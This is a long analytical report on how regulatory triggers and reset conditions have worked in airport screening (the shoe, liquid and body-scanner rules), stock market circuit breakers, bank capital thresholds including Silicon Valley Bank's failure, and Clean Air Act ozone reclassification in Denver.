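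The September 11 attacks support his criticism. After a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the FAA ordered American airlines in Europe and the Middle East to search or X-ray all checked bags and match them to passengers. Yamat reports that on September 10, 2001, the agency still considered explosives the most dangerous threat to an airliner. The next day, 19 men used small knives to take over four planes. Authorities had assumed hijackers would want to negotiate.

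The shoe rule has a similar weakness, because it was fitted too closely to Reid's attempt. Reid and Abdulmutallab both carried non-metallic explosives, which a walk-through metal detector cannot find. Taking off shoes dealt with only one place where a passenger might hide them, so eight years after Reid, Abdulmutallab was still able to bring a bomb on board.

The charge is weaker against the body scanners, which look for many kinds of object anywhere under a passenger's clothes. Abdulmutallab's attempt sped up their introduction, but the TSA was already installing them because metal detectors miss nonmetallic objects. The agency also didn't ban something every time it learned of a new method. In October 2007 it had intelligence that terrorists might use remote controls to set off bombs. It trained officers to inspect remote controls more carefully and let passengers keep them.

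All three plots also targeted flights leaving Europe, where the TSA does not run the checkpoints. The agency can impose requirements on airlines flying to the United States, as it did after the 2009 attempt. But a shoe rule at U.S. checkpoints could stop only imitators who departed from U.S. airports.

### What happens if attackers switch

Blocking a known method is worthwhile if someone would otherwise use it again. A method that nearly worked may attract imitators, since even a failed attack shows others what to try. But attackers may respond to a new rule by switching to another method, which may be worse.

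Suppose a group makes one attempt a year and always chooses the method most likely to succeed. Method A succeeds 40% of the time and kills 100 people when it does, so the group kills an average of 40 people a year. A new rule cuts A's chance of success to 10%. The average number of deaths then depends on which method the group chooses next.

| Attackers' choice | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Average deaths a year |
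|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, before the rule | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Method A again | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Method B, equally deadly | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Method C, deadlier | 30% | 200 | 60 |

If the group keeps using A, the rule saves 30 lives a year. If it switches to B, the rule saves only 10, the difference between its first choice and its second. If it switches to C, the rule causes 20 more deaths a year. With many such groups, some switching to C and the rest staying with A, the rule saves lives overall as long as fewer than 60% switch.

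In the harmful case, C would already have killed more people on average than A before the rule, so a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would have been using C. The rule can therefore make things worse only if attackers care about something else, such as reliability, or if it leads them to consider a method they had overlooked. Terrorists may well prefer a reliable method, since a failed attack can expose the whole group. But people who warn about substitution sometimes wrongly assume that any blocked attacker will find something worse.

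The example also shows the advantage of measures that work against every method. If better intelligence halves the chance of success for A, B and C alike, attackers have no new reason to switch from A, and average deaths fall from 40 to 20.

Evidence about how real attackers respond is thin. U.S. airlines suffered 26 hijackings in 1972 and two in 1973, after the government required screening of all passengers and their bags. Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor who defends the current system in Rahmanan's article, argues that even this primitive screening deterred people. Screening may not explain the whole drop, though, and the figures don't show whether would-be hijackers turned to other crimes. In October 2010, less than a year after the underwear bomb, authorities found devices in printer cartridges on cargo planes. That fits the substitution theory, but the timing alone doesn't show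 that passenger screening caused the shift to cargo.

The lack of another shoe bomb is weak evidence too. Mandatory shoe removal lasted almost 19 years. If attempts without the rule would have come at random, once every 20 years on average, there was a 39% chance of seeing none in that time.

### Were the scanners worth the money?

Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, avoid having to predict terrorists' behavior by asking how many attacks there would have to be for the scanners to pay for themselves. Their formula is

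net benefit = *p* × *L* × *R* − *C*,

where *p* is the yearly number of attacks that would succeed without the scanners, *L* is the loss from one attack, *R* is the share of the risk that the scanners remove, and *C* is their yearly cost. They took *C* to be $1.2 billion, based on the TSA's plan for 1,800 machines. They let *L* range from $2 billion to $50 billion and *R* from 5% to 10%. They kept *R* low partly because other safeguards exist and homemade bombs often fail.

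With the middle values, an attack costs $26 billion and the scanners remove 7.5% of the risk. They then break even at 1.2 / (26 × 0.075), or about 0.6 attacks a year. In their full simulation, Stewart and Mueller likewise found that the scanners would justify their cost only if there were more than one attack from American airports every two years. To be 90% certain that the scanners were worthwhile, one would have to expect 1.6 to 3.3 such attacks a year. In earlier work, they found that stronger cockpit doors were very cost-effective, but that armed air marshals, at over $1 billion a year, were not.

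The TSA's own 2016 analysis found that the scanners would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the plane. This result is closer to Stewart and Mueller's than it seems, because the TSA counts attacks prevented, while Stewart and Mueller count attacks that would occur without the scanners. If scanners stop only 7.5% of attacks, preventing one every 23.5 years requires an attack about every 21 months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what share of attacks the scanners would stop.

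The TSA ended up with about 793 machines, at an annualized cost of $205 million. At that cost, and with Stewart and Mueller's middle values for the other inputs, the scanners would break even if there were one attack every nine or ten years. Fewer machines presumably remove less risk, so this estimate is generous to the scanners. Still, the case against them is less overwhelming than it was at the original $1.2 billion.

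Both calculations leave out some effects. The TSA says scanners may also deter attackers who never reach an airport, which is plausible but hard to measure. But Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that airport security as a whole causes at least 500 extra road deaths a year, because some travelers avoid it by driving, which is far more dangerous than flying.

### Screeners who missed the test items

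Cost-benefit estimates also depend on screeners finding what they are looking for. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. According to International Airport Review, a source told ABC News that the failure rate in another round of tests was around 80%.

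A badly enforced rule does little. If screeners stopped only three attempts in 70, the rule in the example above would lower method A's chance of success from 40% to about 38%, saving fewer than two lives a year. Attackers would still choose A because it would remain their best option.

The tests do not prove that real checkpoints are this weak against every attacker. Investigators may know more about screening than a typical terrorist does, and outsiders cannot judge how difficult the tests were because the full results are classified. Screening might also deter people who overestimate it, but only if they don't believe news of the test results. Price wants newer tests because equipment and procedures have changed. The TSA was slow to act on some earlier tests. A 2019 government audit cited by Rahmanan found that nine weaknesses exposed by undercover tests were still formally unresolved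 in September 2018.

### How the shoe rule ended

The shoe rule had no expiry date, unlike some counter-terrorism laws, and no reset condition. Nobody had to justify keeping it, and an official who ended it risked being blamed if there was another shoe bomb. Members of PreCheck, the TSA's program for travelers who pay a fee and pass a background check, have been able to keep their shoes on since 2013, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). This may have reduced the pressure for a wider change, since frequent flyers had the most reason to join.

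On July 8, 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the shoes-off requirement for everyone. TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) emphasized hospitality and shorter waits. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) reported that Noem also said better technology and several layers of screening had made the rule unnecessary.

After covert tests at checkpoints, the department's inspector general sent Noem an urgent letter on August 26, seven weeks after the change. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that his investigators questioned whether the technology could detect threats in footwear well enough for the new policy. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, so the agency that had to fix the problem could not see the finding. Noem told Congress that the department had carried out all the recommendations,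 but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this.

Federal law and department policy required a formal response to the audit within 90 days. This deadline was the closest thing to an automatic rule in the episode, and the department missed it without any immediate penalty. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded the return of the shoe rule, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. Officials had tightened and later loosened the rule for political reasons, without first having to show publicly that either change matched the risk.

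### Still three ounces, more or less

The liquids rule remains in force. When the TSA introduced it in 2006, the agency's head, Kip Hawley, hoped that new machines could soon detect explosives at checkpoints. "A year from now you will know a whole lot more," he said (AviationPros, *U.S. to Relax Ban of Liquids on Planes*). *TSA Won't Drop Liquid Rule Anytime Soon* (McCarthy, 2024) reported that replacing enough scanners would take until at least 2040.

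In September 2026 the TSA said it was considering letting some PreCheck members bring full water bottles. Katie Couric Media's *25 Years After 9/11, Airport Security Is Changing Once Again* reports that the change would begin at selected airports with newer scanners, and that the agency lacks the machines and money to extend it nationwide. In Britain, Heathrow, Edinburgh and Birmingham already allow containers of up to two liters because they have installed new scanners, according to Baker's *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*.

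### What a reset condition would have changed

A good reset condition for the liquids rule would resemble the British approach, ending the limit at each airport once its scanners had passed a test for detecting liquid explosives. American travelers would know what had to happen before the limit ended, and Congress could see how much that would cost. The limit might still have lasted many years at smaller airports, because the condition would not have provided money for the scanners.

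The TSA could have promised to end the shoe rule wherever independent testers found that screening worked equally well with shoes on. That would have forced someone to run the tests long before 2025. Given what the inspector general reported, it might also have kept the rule in place longer. A reset condition prevents a rule from surviving through neglect, but it can also prevent a popular secretary from ending the rule too early with an announcement.

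A fixed number of quiet years would work even less well here than for accidents, because terrorists who knew the date could wait for it. Secrecy is a more serious problem for a condition based on tests, because publishing the results could help attackers. But the inspector general could certify that an airport had passed without releasing the details. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, their comments on the scanner rule, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) similarly argued that the TSA could publish its cost-benefit reasoning without revealing technical details or information about threats.

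## Finance: trading halts and bank capital thresholds

Stock exchanges use market-wide circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading if share prices fall by a set percentage in a day. US banking law also sets thresholds in advance, for the capital a bank holds, but it gives regulators weeks or months to respond. The exchanges have changed their thresholds several times since 1988, but the banking law still uses the five categories that Congress created in 1991. Auditors have warned for years that these categories trigger action too late.

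### Thresholds that tightened by themselves

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The next day, trading broke down in many stocks, and several options and futures exchanges suspended business at different times. Rumors spread that some clearinghouses, which settle trades between brokers, had failed. A presidential task force concluded that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

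From October 1988, exchanges stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell by 250 points (12%) in a day, and for two hours if it fell by 400 points (19%). Officials expected to review the thresholds every quarter to keep the percentages about the same, but the exchanges left them unchanged as share prices rose. By July 1996 the same point declines amounted to only 4.5% and 7%, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule had become much stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. Regulators were worried by 1995, but any change needed the exchanges' agreement, and the exchanges did not raise the thresholds to 350 and 550 points until early 1997.

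The 350-point threshold was still too low. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell by 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for the first time under the rule. The Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Most firms told the SEC that the 30-minute halt did no harm but little good, because trading had been orderly. When the market reopened, prices fell quickly to the 550-point threshold, which ended the session half an hour early. The next day the Dow rose by 4.7%.

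Nearly all the firms believed that fear of an early market close had made the close inevitable. Large stocks fell an average of 0.10% a minute between the two halts, more than three times as fast as in the hour and a half before the first halt. But the SEC's staff did not think a single afternoon could prove the rule was responsible. Earlier that day, the Dow had come within seven points of the first threshold and then recovered about 70 points.

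In April 1998 the exchanges changed to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which they converted into points every quarter. They also cancelled the 10% halt from 2:30 p.m. onward, so that a late fall would no longer prevent a normal close.

### The crash that the rule missed

On May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. The market-wide rule did not halt trading, because the drop was just short of the 10% needed for the first halt. Even a larger drop would not have triggered that halt after 2:30. The exchanges had added this exemption in response to the unnecessary closure of 1997, which it would have prevented, but it left the market without that halt during the 2010 crash.

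The crash also showed that a few shares can collapse while the market as a whole falls much less, a problem that no index threshold could solve. *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* (Moise, 2023) describes the first remedy, a five-minute halt in any stock that moved by 10% within five minutes. The exchanges later replaced this with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a price band around the stock's average over the previous five minutes. The band's width is a set percentage of that average (Posner, *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*). The band blocks a one-cent trade before it happens, whereas the earlier rule reacted to trades that had already taken place.

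The exchanges now halt trading across the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, but each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

| Revision | Market-wide thresholds | Problem it answered |
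|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | Disorderly halts in October 1987 |
| Early 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | Rising prices had made the old thresholds too strict |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | An early closure after a moderate fall in October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | The crash of May 2010 caused no halt |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and trading firms, compares this history to a pendulum. It says that in 2012 the industry in effect chose thresholds between ones that had proved too low and ones that had proved too high. That choice had some basis, because the industry had by then seen one false alarm and one missed crash. But it had only those two cases, and the rule did not halt trading again for years.

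### China's four-day rule

China introduced its own circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after its main share index, the CSI 300, fell 45% in three months the previous summer. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On January 7, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. Trading resumed at 9:57 and ended a minute later. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days.

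Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for the regulator as saying the rule was "not the main reason for the market slump" but that it had done more harm than good. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2016), reports that the regulator also said the rule had amplified volatility. Analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

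China's thresholds were also very similar to the American ones of October 1997, when trading stopped after a 4.5% fall and ended for the day after a fall of about 7%. The SEC's staff had published its criticism of that design more than 17 years before China adopted its rule. China's regulator was responding to the country's 2015 crash, and the rule it chose would have halted trading often during that crash. In a market that volatile, ordinary bad days could also trigger it.

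### Selling before the doors close

Someone who needs to sell shares today and expects a trading halt has a reason to sell immediately. If many people do this, they push the price down to the threshold and cause the halt they expected. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it means the trigger changes the behavior it is supposed to measure.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017; later version with Hao Xing, 2024) derives the effect from a mathematical model in which two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow. The optimists can borrow money to hold extra shares, which is reasonably safe as long as they can sell if bad news arrives. If the market closes for the rest of the session, they can't sell and may be unable to repay. They therefore have to sell the extra shares before the closure, and the price must fall far enough for the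 pessimists to buy them.

Suppose the optimists think a share is worth $100 and the pessimists think it is worth $90. In the model, the normal price is an average of these values, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists hold 80% of the wealth, the price is $98. At the moment of closure it falls to $90, because the pessimists' valuation alone sets the price. If each group held half the wealth, the price would fall only from $95 to $90. The halt can therefore have a larger effect when pessimists hold less of the wealth, which Chen and colleagues found surprising.

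Investors who foresee this will start selling before the price reaches the threshold, which makes the market more volatile as the price approaches it. For example, suppose the index is one percentage point above the threshold and moves randomly, with no trend. If *s* is the standard deviation of its movement over the rest of the day, in percentage points, the chance that it touches the threshold is 2Φ(−1/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *s* = 1, the chance is about 32%. If fear of a halt raises *s* to 1.5, the chance is about 50%.

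A regulator who bases a threshold on past prices will underestimate how often the rule will halt trading, because those prices come from a time when nobody was selling to avoid a halt. Chen and colleagues warn that the resulting threshold can be much too tight.

The 2017 version of the model assumes that the market works perfectly without a circuit breaker, so a halt has no panic to calm and can only do harm. In the published version, a halt can hurt or help investors overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

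### Does the magnet effect exist?

Chen and colleagues also studied trading from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the future value of the index. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached a threshold, it became more volatile, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. Volatility rose faster and faster near the threshold, as the model predicts. This is suggestive, but markets usually approach a threshold because of alarming news, which also makes prices volatile.

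Jian, Zhu and colleagues addressed this problem in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* by comparing second-by-second futures prices under China's rule with those from a period without it, when the index also moved enough to have caused a halt. They found no magnet effect on the general direction of prices or on ordinary volatility. But sudden jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold, which did not happen in the period without the rule. Traders also demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of offers to trade with them did not increase. The rule existed for only four days, which weakens the study. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

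Other evidence points the opposite way. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short interruptions on two large European exchanges and found that trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the trigger. No study of market-wide halts can have nearly as large a sample. But the interruptions were brief, so traders had less reason to fear them than a closure for the rest of the day. That difference may also explain why suspicion in 1997 fell mainly on the second threshold.

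In 2016 an advisory subcommittee cited China's experience and suggested raising the first threshold of the American rule from 7% back to 10%, but the exchanges kept it at 7%. The rule had its first serious test in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic reached the United States. Falls of 7% halted trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. Three of these halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. The index never reached the second threshold, as its largest fall during any of these days was 12.18%.

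The MWCB Working Group found that all S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and that prices became less erratic after trading resumed. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that the 7% and 13% thresholds showed no magnet effect. It argued partly that prices kept falling after the first halt, which suggested that the 7% threshold had not drawn them toward it. But a magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt, and three of the halts came too early in the day for anyone to observe much. Better evidence is that the index came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold on March 16 but did not reach it. The group was also judging a rule that its own members had written and operated.

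*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes Hui Chen as seeing "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" that month, so the market might have managed without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* concludes that the halts helped. It reports that prices were more volatile just after the market reopened, but people bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* is also favorable, but it is a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examines nine halts in six countries that month. Prices moved faster as they neared the limit, but in most cases trading volume fell, which does not look like a rush to sell.

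The evidence shows that not every halt attracts prices. This magnet effect seems most likely when the threshold is low for the market and the halt is long. Chen recommends basing thresholds on a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as a fall in prices. The second suggestion would reduce false alarms, but officials would find disorder harder to define in advance than a 7% fall.

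On April 10, 2026, the SEC allowed the Nasdaq exchange to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The SEC (2026) then approved overnight price bands for individual stocks without waiting for a crash, before the exchanges had begun overnight trading. The exchanges proposed the bands as a temporary measure under the LULD Plan, the agreement that governs them. They copied the bands from ones already used by smaller trading systems and plan to design better ones once they have data.

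### Five categories of bank

Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) point out in *Circuit breakers and market runs* that a collapse in share prices can resemble a bank run. In both, people hurry to sell their shares or withdraw their money before others do. An exchange can interrupt the selling by halting trading for 15 minutes, but a bank that stops paying its depositors has failed. Banking law is therefore designed to trigger intervention when a bank's capital falls, before a run starts.

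Capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures most deposits up to $250,000. In the 1980s, regulators allowed many insolvent savings institutions to stay open in the hope that they would recover. Some of them made risky investments with insured deposits, and the cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In response, Congress created Prompt Corrective Action in 1991, a system meant to make such delays much harder.

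Like the nuclear regulator's response table, it sorts institutions into five categories and prescribes a response for each. The table below gives two of the ratios regulators use. The first compares capital with assets weighted by risk, and the second compares a narrower measure of capital with total assets.

| Category | Ratios | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% and 5% | No special restrictions |
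| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% and 4% | The bank needs permission to accept deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% or 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, limit its growth, and get approval for new branches or acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% or 3% | The regulator must also take stronger measures, such as making the bank sell shares, accept a merger or replace its managers |
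| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must generally put the bank under outside control within 90 days |

The bank's regulator and the FDIC can agree on an exception to the 90-day deadline if they document why another course would better protect the insurance fund. They can renew the exception, but after about nine months the law requires closure unless the bank is solvent, is improving and meets several other conditions. A bank leaves the lower categories by rebuilding its capital. Regulators can treat a bank as one category lower if they find it unsafe, but they cannot use this power to place it in the lowest category.

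The law also automatically requires an investigation when a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, now $50 million. An inspector general must examine why the bank failed and how the regulator had supervised it.

### Closing banks too late

Nearly 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, costing the insurance fund about $73 billion. In 2011, GAO assessed how the 1991 system had performed and found that every bank that had gone through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

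GAO's main explanation was that capital falls only when a bank records its losses, usually after problems with its loans, earnings or management have appeared. A bank can lend recklessly for years while reporting good profits and adequate capital. Suppose a bank reports assets of $1 billion and has just fallen to the 2% threshold, so it owes $980 million. If the FDIC can get only $900 million for the assets, closing the bank that same day would still leave a shortfall of $80 million.

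In 2011, the inspectors general of the banking agencies similarly found that regulators had generally applied the rules as written, but that a system based on capital could limit losses only so much. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond later compared community banks that failed in 2007–13 with those that failed in 1986–92. Losses relative to bank size were higher in the later crisis, when the 1991 law was in force. The later property crash may have been worse for such banks, so the comparison does not show that the law increased losses.

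Looking only at failed banks also leaves out any that the thresholds saved. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios in the mid-1990s without taking more credit risk. The trigger was useful here because managers who feared the restrictions kept capital well above the threshold. Regulators told GAO that the system also encouraged banks to find new capital and made closures more orderly.

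GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers besides capital. Measures of loan quality and liquidity (a bank's ability to raise cash quickly) had helped predict failures one or two years ahead. Regulators already had the power to act on such warnings, but GAO found that they did not do so consistently.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its parent company's main capital ratio was about 12%, and a bank needs 6.5% on that measure to count as well capitalized. The bank failed on March 10, 2023, without ever having fallen below the well-capitalized category.

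Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were low. The Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero to over 4% during 2022, and the market value of the bonds fell. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses on bonds it intends to keep until they mature, because the borrower will eventually repay in full. Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of these unrecorded losses, and its parent's total equity was only about $16 billion.

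Ignoring the losses made sense only if the bank could hold the securities until they matured. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and they were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. An undercapitalized bank has 45 days to submit a plan, which is much longer than this run took.

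The bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve had seen some of the problems. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, and staff had spent months preparing an enforcement action on its weak governance and risk management. On interest-rate risk, they had issued only a finding, in November 2022. No threshold forced them to complete the enforcement action or a planned downgrade of the bank's rating, and both were unfinished when it failed. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had underestimated the danger and acted too slowly.

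### What changed afterwards

The government first responded with emergency measures, protecting all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. Until March 2024, the Federal Reserve also offered banks loans against the face value of their bonds, so that they could raise cash without selling the bonds at a loss. These measures helped contain the run but did not change when regulators must act.

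In July 2023, regulators proposed that all banks with at least $100 billion in assets subtract losses on bonds they might sell from their capital. A 2019 rule had let banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size leave these losses out. The regulators had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2024. The change would not have triggered Prompt Corrective Action at Silicon Valley Bank, because subtracting these losses would have lowered its parent's capital ratio only from about 12% to about 10%. The bank's much larger losses were on bonds it planned to keep.

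Counting those losses too would have exposed the problem, but it would also have caused false alarms. American banks had about $620 billion in unrealized losses on securities at the end of 2022, and most of the banks survived because their depositors stayed. The danger came from large losses combined with depositors who could leave at once, so a trigger would have to measure both.

In 2024, GAO returned to its 2011 advice and asked Congress to consider triggers that would require action on unsafe practices before they damage a bank's capital. In October 2025, by contrast, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed that examiners concentrate their formal criticism on practices that could cause material financial harm. This could direct more attention to risks like Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, but it could also make it harder for examiners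 to act on poor management while a bank still looks profitable.

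## Laws that change by default: clean-air reclassification and sunset clauses

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could leave a planned downgrade unfinished because it took effect only when they acted. Congress tried to prevent similar delays in reducing ozone, the main component of smog, when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. An area that misses its ozone deadline moves to a stricter class "by operation of law", without a vote or a new regulation. Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the default loosens the rules.

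### Five classes of ozone area

Since 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has limited ozone to 70 parts per billion (ppb), averaged over eight hours. Each year, officials take the fourth-highest daily reading at each monitor, then average these readings over three years. If the average at any monitor is above 70 ppb, the area is in "nonattainment". The U.S. Code's *Classifications and attainment dates* sorts these areas into five classes, and another section, *Plan submissions and requirements*, sets out what areas in each class must do.

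| Class | Years to meet the limit | Yearly emissions that make a plant a "major source" | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | 100 tons | 1.1 to 1 |
| Moderate | 6 | 100 tons | 1.15 to 1 |
| Serious | 9 | 50 tons | 1.2 to 1 |
| Severe | 15 or 17 | 25 tons | 1.3 to 1 |
| Extreme | 20 | 10 tons | 1.5 to 1 |

Before a company builds or expands a major source, it must secure pollution cuts elsewhere, known as offsets, that are larger than the new emissions. A new plant that would emit 100 tons a year of volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone, needs 110 tons of offsets in a Marginal area and normally 150 tons in an Extreme one. A plant that emits 30 tons a year is not a major source in a Serious area, but it becomes one if the area is reclassified as Severe.

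An area that misses its deadline moves up at least one class, unless it is already Severe or Extreme. If a Severe area misses its deadline, its major sources must pay a yearly fee on every ton they emit above 80% of a baseline level, and some of the rules for Extreme areas may then apply to it.

To meet the reset condition and leave nonattainment, an area must meet the limit, satisfy the requirements of its class, show that lasting and enforceable emission cuts caused the improvement, and have a plan to keep its air clean for at least ten years. Improvement caused by a few cool summers therefore doesn't qualify. EPA's *8-Hour Ozone (2015) Designated Area/State Information* (2026) lists 55 areas, of which 47 were still in nonattainment at the end of October.

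### Denver moves up

Denver and the surrounding counties are in nonattainment under both the 2015 limit and an older limit of 75 ppb, and each limit has its own deadlines. The Regional Air Quality Council's *Ozone (2015 8-Hour Standard)* and EPA's *Denver Metro North Front Range Area Ozone Planning* (2025) cover much of the history.

| Limit | Deadline | Move | When EPA made the move final |
|---|---|---|---|
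| 75 ppb | July 2018 | Moderate to Serious | December 2019 |
| 75 ppb | July 2021 | Serious to Severe | October 2022 |
| 70 ppb | August 2021 | Marginal to Moderate | October 2022 |
| 70 ppb | August 2024 | Moderate to Serious, at Colorado's request | July 2024 |

The law gives EPA six months after a deadline to determine whether an area met it. In Denver's three involuntary moves, EPA missed that limit by eight to 11 months. "By operation of law" means EPA cannot choose the new class once it finds that an area has failed. But the area doesn't move until EPA makes that finding, and nothing happens automatically if EPA is late. Environmental groups can sue, but that takes time too. The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that EPA proposed the move to Severe after advocates had complained for months that its deadline had passed.

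Colorado caused part of the first delay. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reports that Governor John Hickenlooper asked for an extension in 2018 and that his successor, Jared Polis, withdrew the request the following March. By then, EPA had proposed to grant the extension.

The move to Severe under the older limit halved the major-source threshold to 25 tons, so many more plants needed new permits, and gas stations had to sell cleaner-burning gasoline by June 2024. But Denver's official ozone level was 79 ppb around the time of the move to Serious, according to Westword, and 81 ppb for 2022–2024. Ozone might have been worse without the controls, since weather and smoke also affect it. The area had 23 days above 70 ppb in 2025 and 51 in 2026 by early August, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

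The backup measures also did not work as Congress intended, because they have to be prepared before they are triggered and Colorado's were not ready in time. A Serious area's plan must include measures that start "without further action by the State or the Administrator" if the area misses a milestone. In 2023 EPA rejected the contingency measures in Colorado's Serious plan for the older limit, although the area had already missed that plan's deadline. EPA approved such measures only in April 2026, in *Air Plan Approval; Colorado; Serious Attainment Plan Contingency Measures and RACT Requirements*. By then the area had been in the Severe class for more than three years.

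### Asking for the stricter class

A state can ask EPA to move an area to a higher class early, and EPA must grant the request. A higher class also comes with a later deadline. Ten days before the Moderate deadline, EPA's *Clean Air Act Reclassification; Colorado; Reclassification of the Denver Metro/North Front Range* (2024) granted Colorado's request to move the area to Serious. The area gained three years and no longer had to submit some of the plans required of a Moderate area, including computer modeling to show how it would meet the limit.

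In March 2025 Colorado asked to move up again, to Severe. CPR News' *Colorado’s Front Range had a less smoggy summer thanks to cooler weather* (2025) reports that this would push the deadline from 2027 to 2033. According to The Colorado Sun, it would also help the state avoid being penalized with a requirement for two tons of offsets per ton of new pollution and the loss of federal highway money. In return, the state would accept the rules for Severe areas, but most of the Denver area already had to follow them because of its class under the older limit. The rules would mainly extend to far northern Weld County, an oil and gas region.

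Other states do this too. PEER (2024), a group that supports environmental whistleblowers, lists Dallas, Houston and San Antonio among the areas that moved to a higher classification at their state's request.

The best argument for these requests is that they bring stricter rules sooner. If Colorado had waited until it missed its August 2024 deadline, EPA would have had until February 2025 to determine that it had failed and, judging by its past record, would have taken until late that year. Admitting that an area cannot meet its deadline may also produce a more realistic plan. But the state can repeat the request until there is no higher class left. EPA's *State Implementation Plan Submittal Deadlines and Implementation Requirements* (2025) partly addresses this problem by setting default deadlines for the plans that reclassified areas must submit.

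### Smoke that doesn't count

EPA can also exclude readings caused by exceptional events such as wildfires. In February 2023, almost a year late, it found that Detroit had missed its 2021 deadline and moved the area from Marginal to Moderate. In May it declared that the area had met the limit, excluding some high readings that Michigan blamed on smoke. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged both decisions.

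*Sierra Club v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2025) summarizes Judge White's opinion. The court accepted the exclusion of the smoke readings but put Detroit back in nonattainment because Michigan had not met the pollution-control requirements that came with the Moderate class. EPA (2026) explains that the dispute was over the words "has met," which mean that a state must fulfill the requirements before an area can leave nonattainment.

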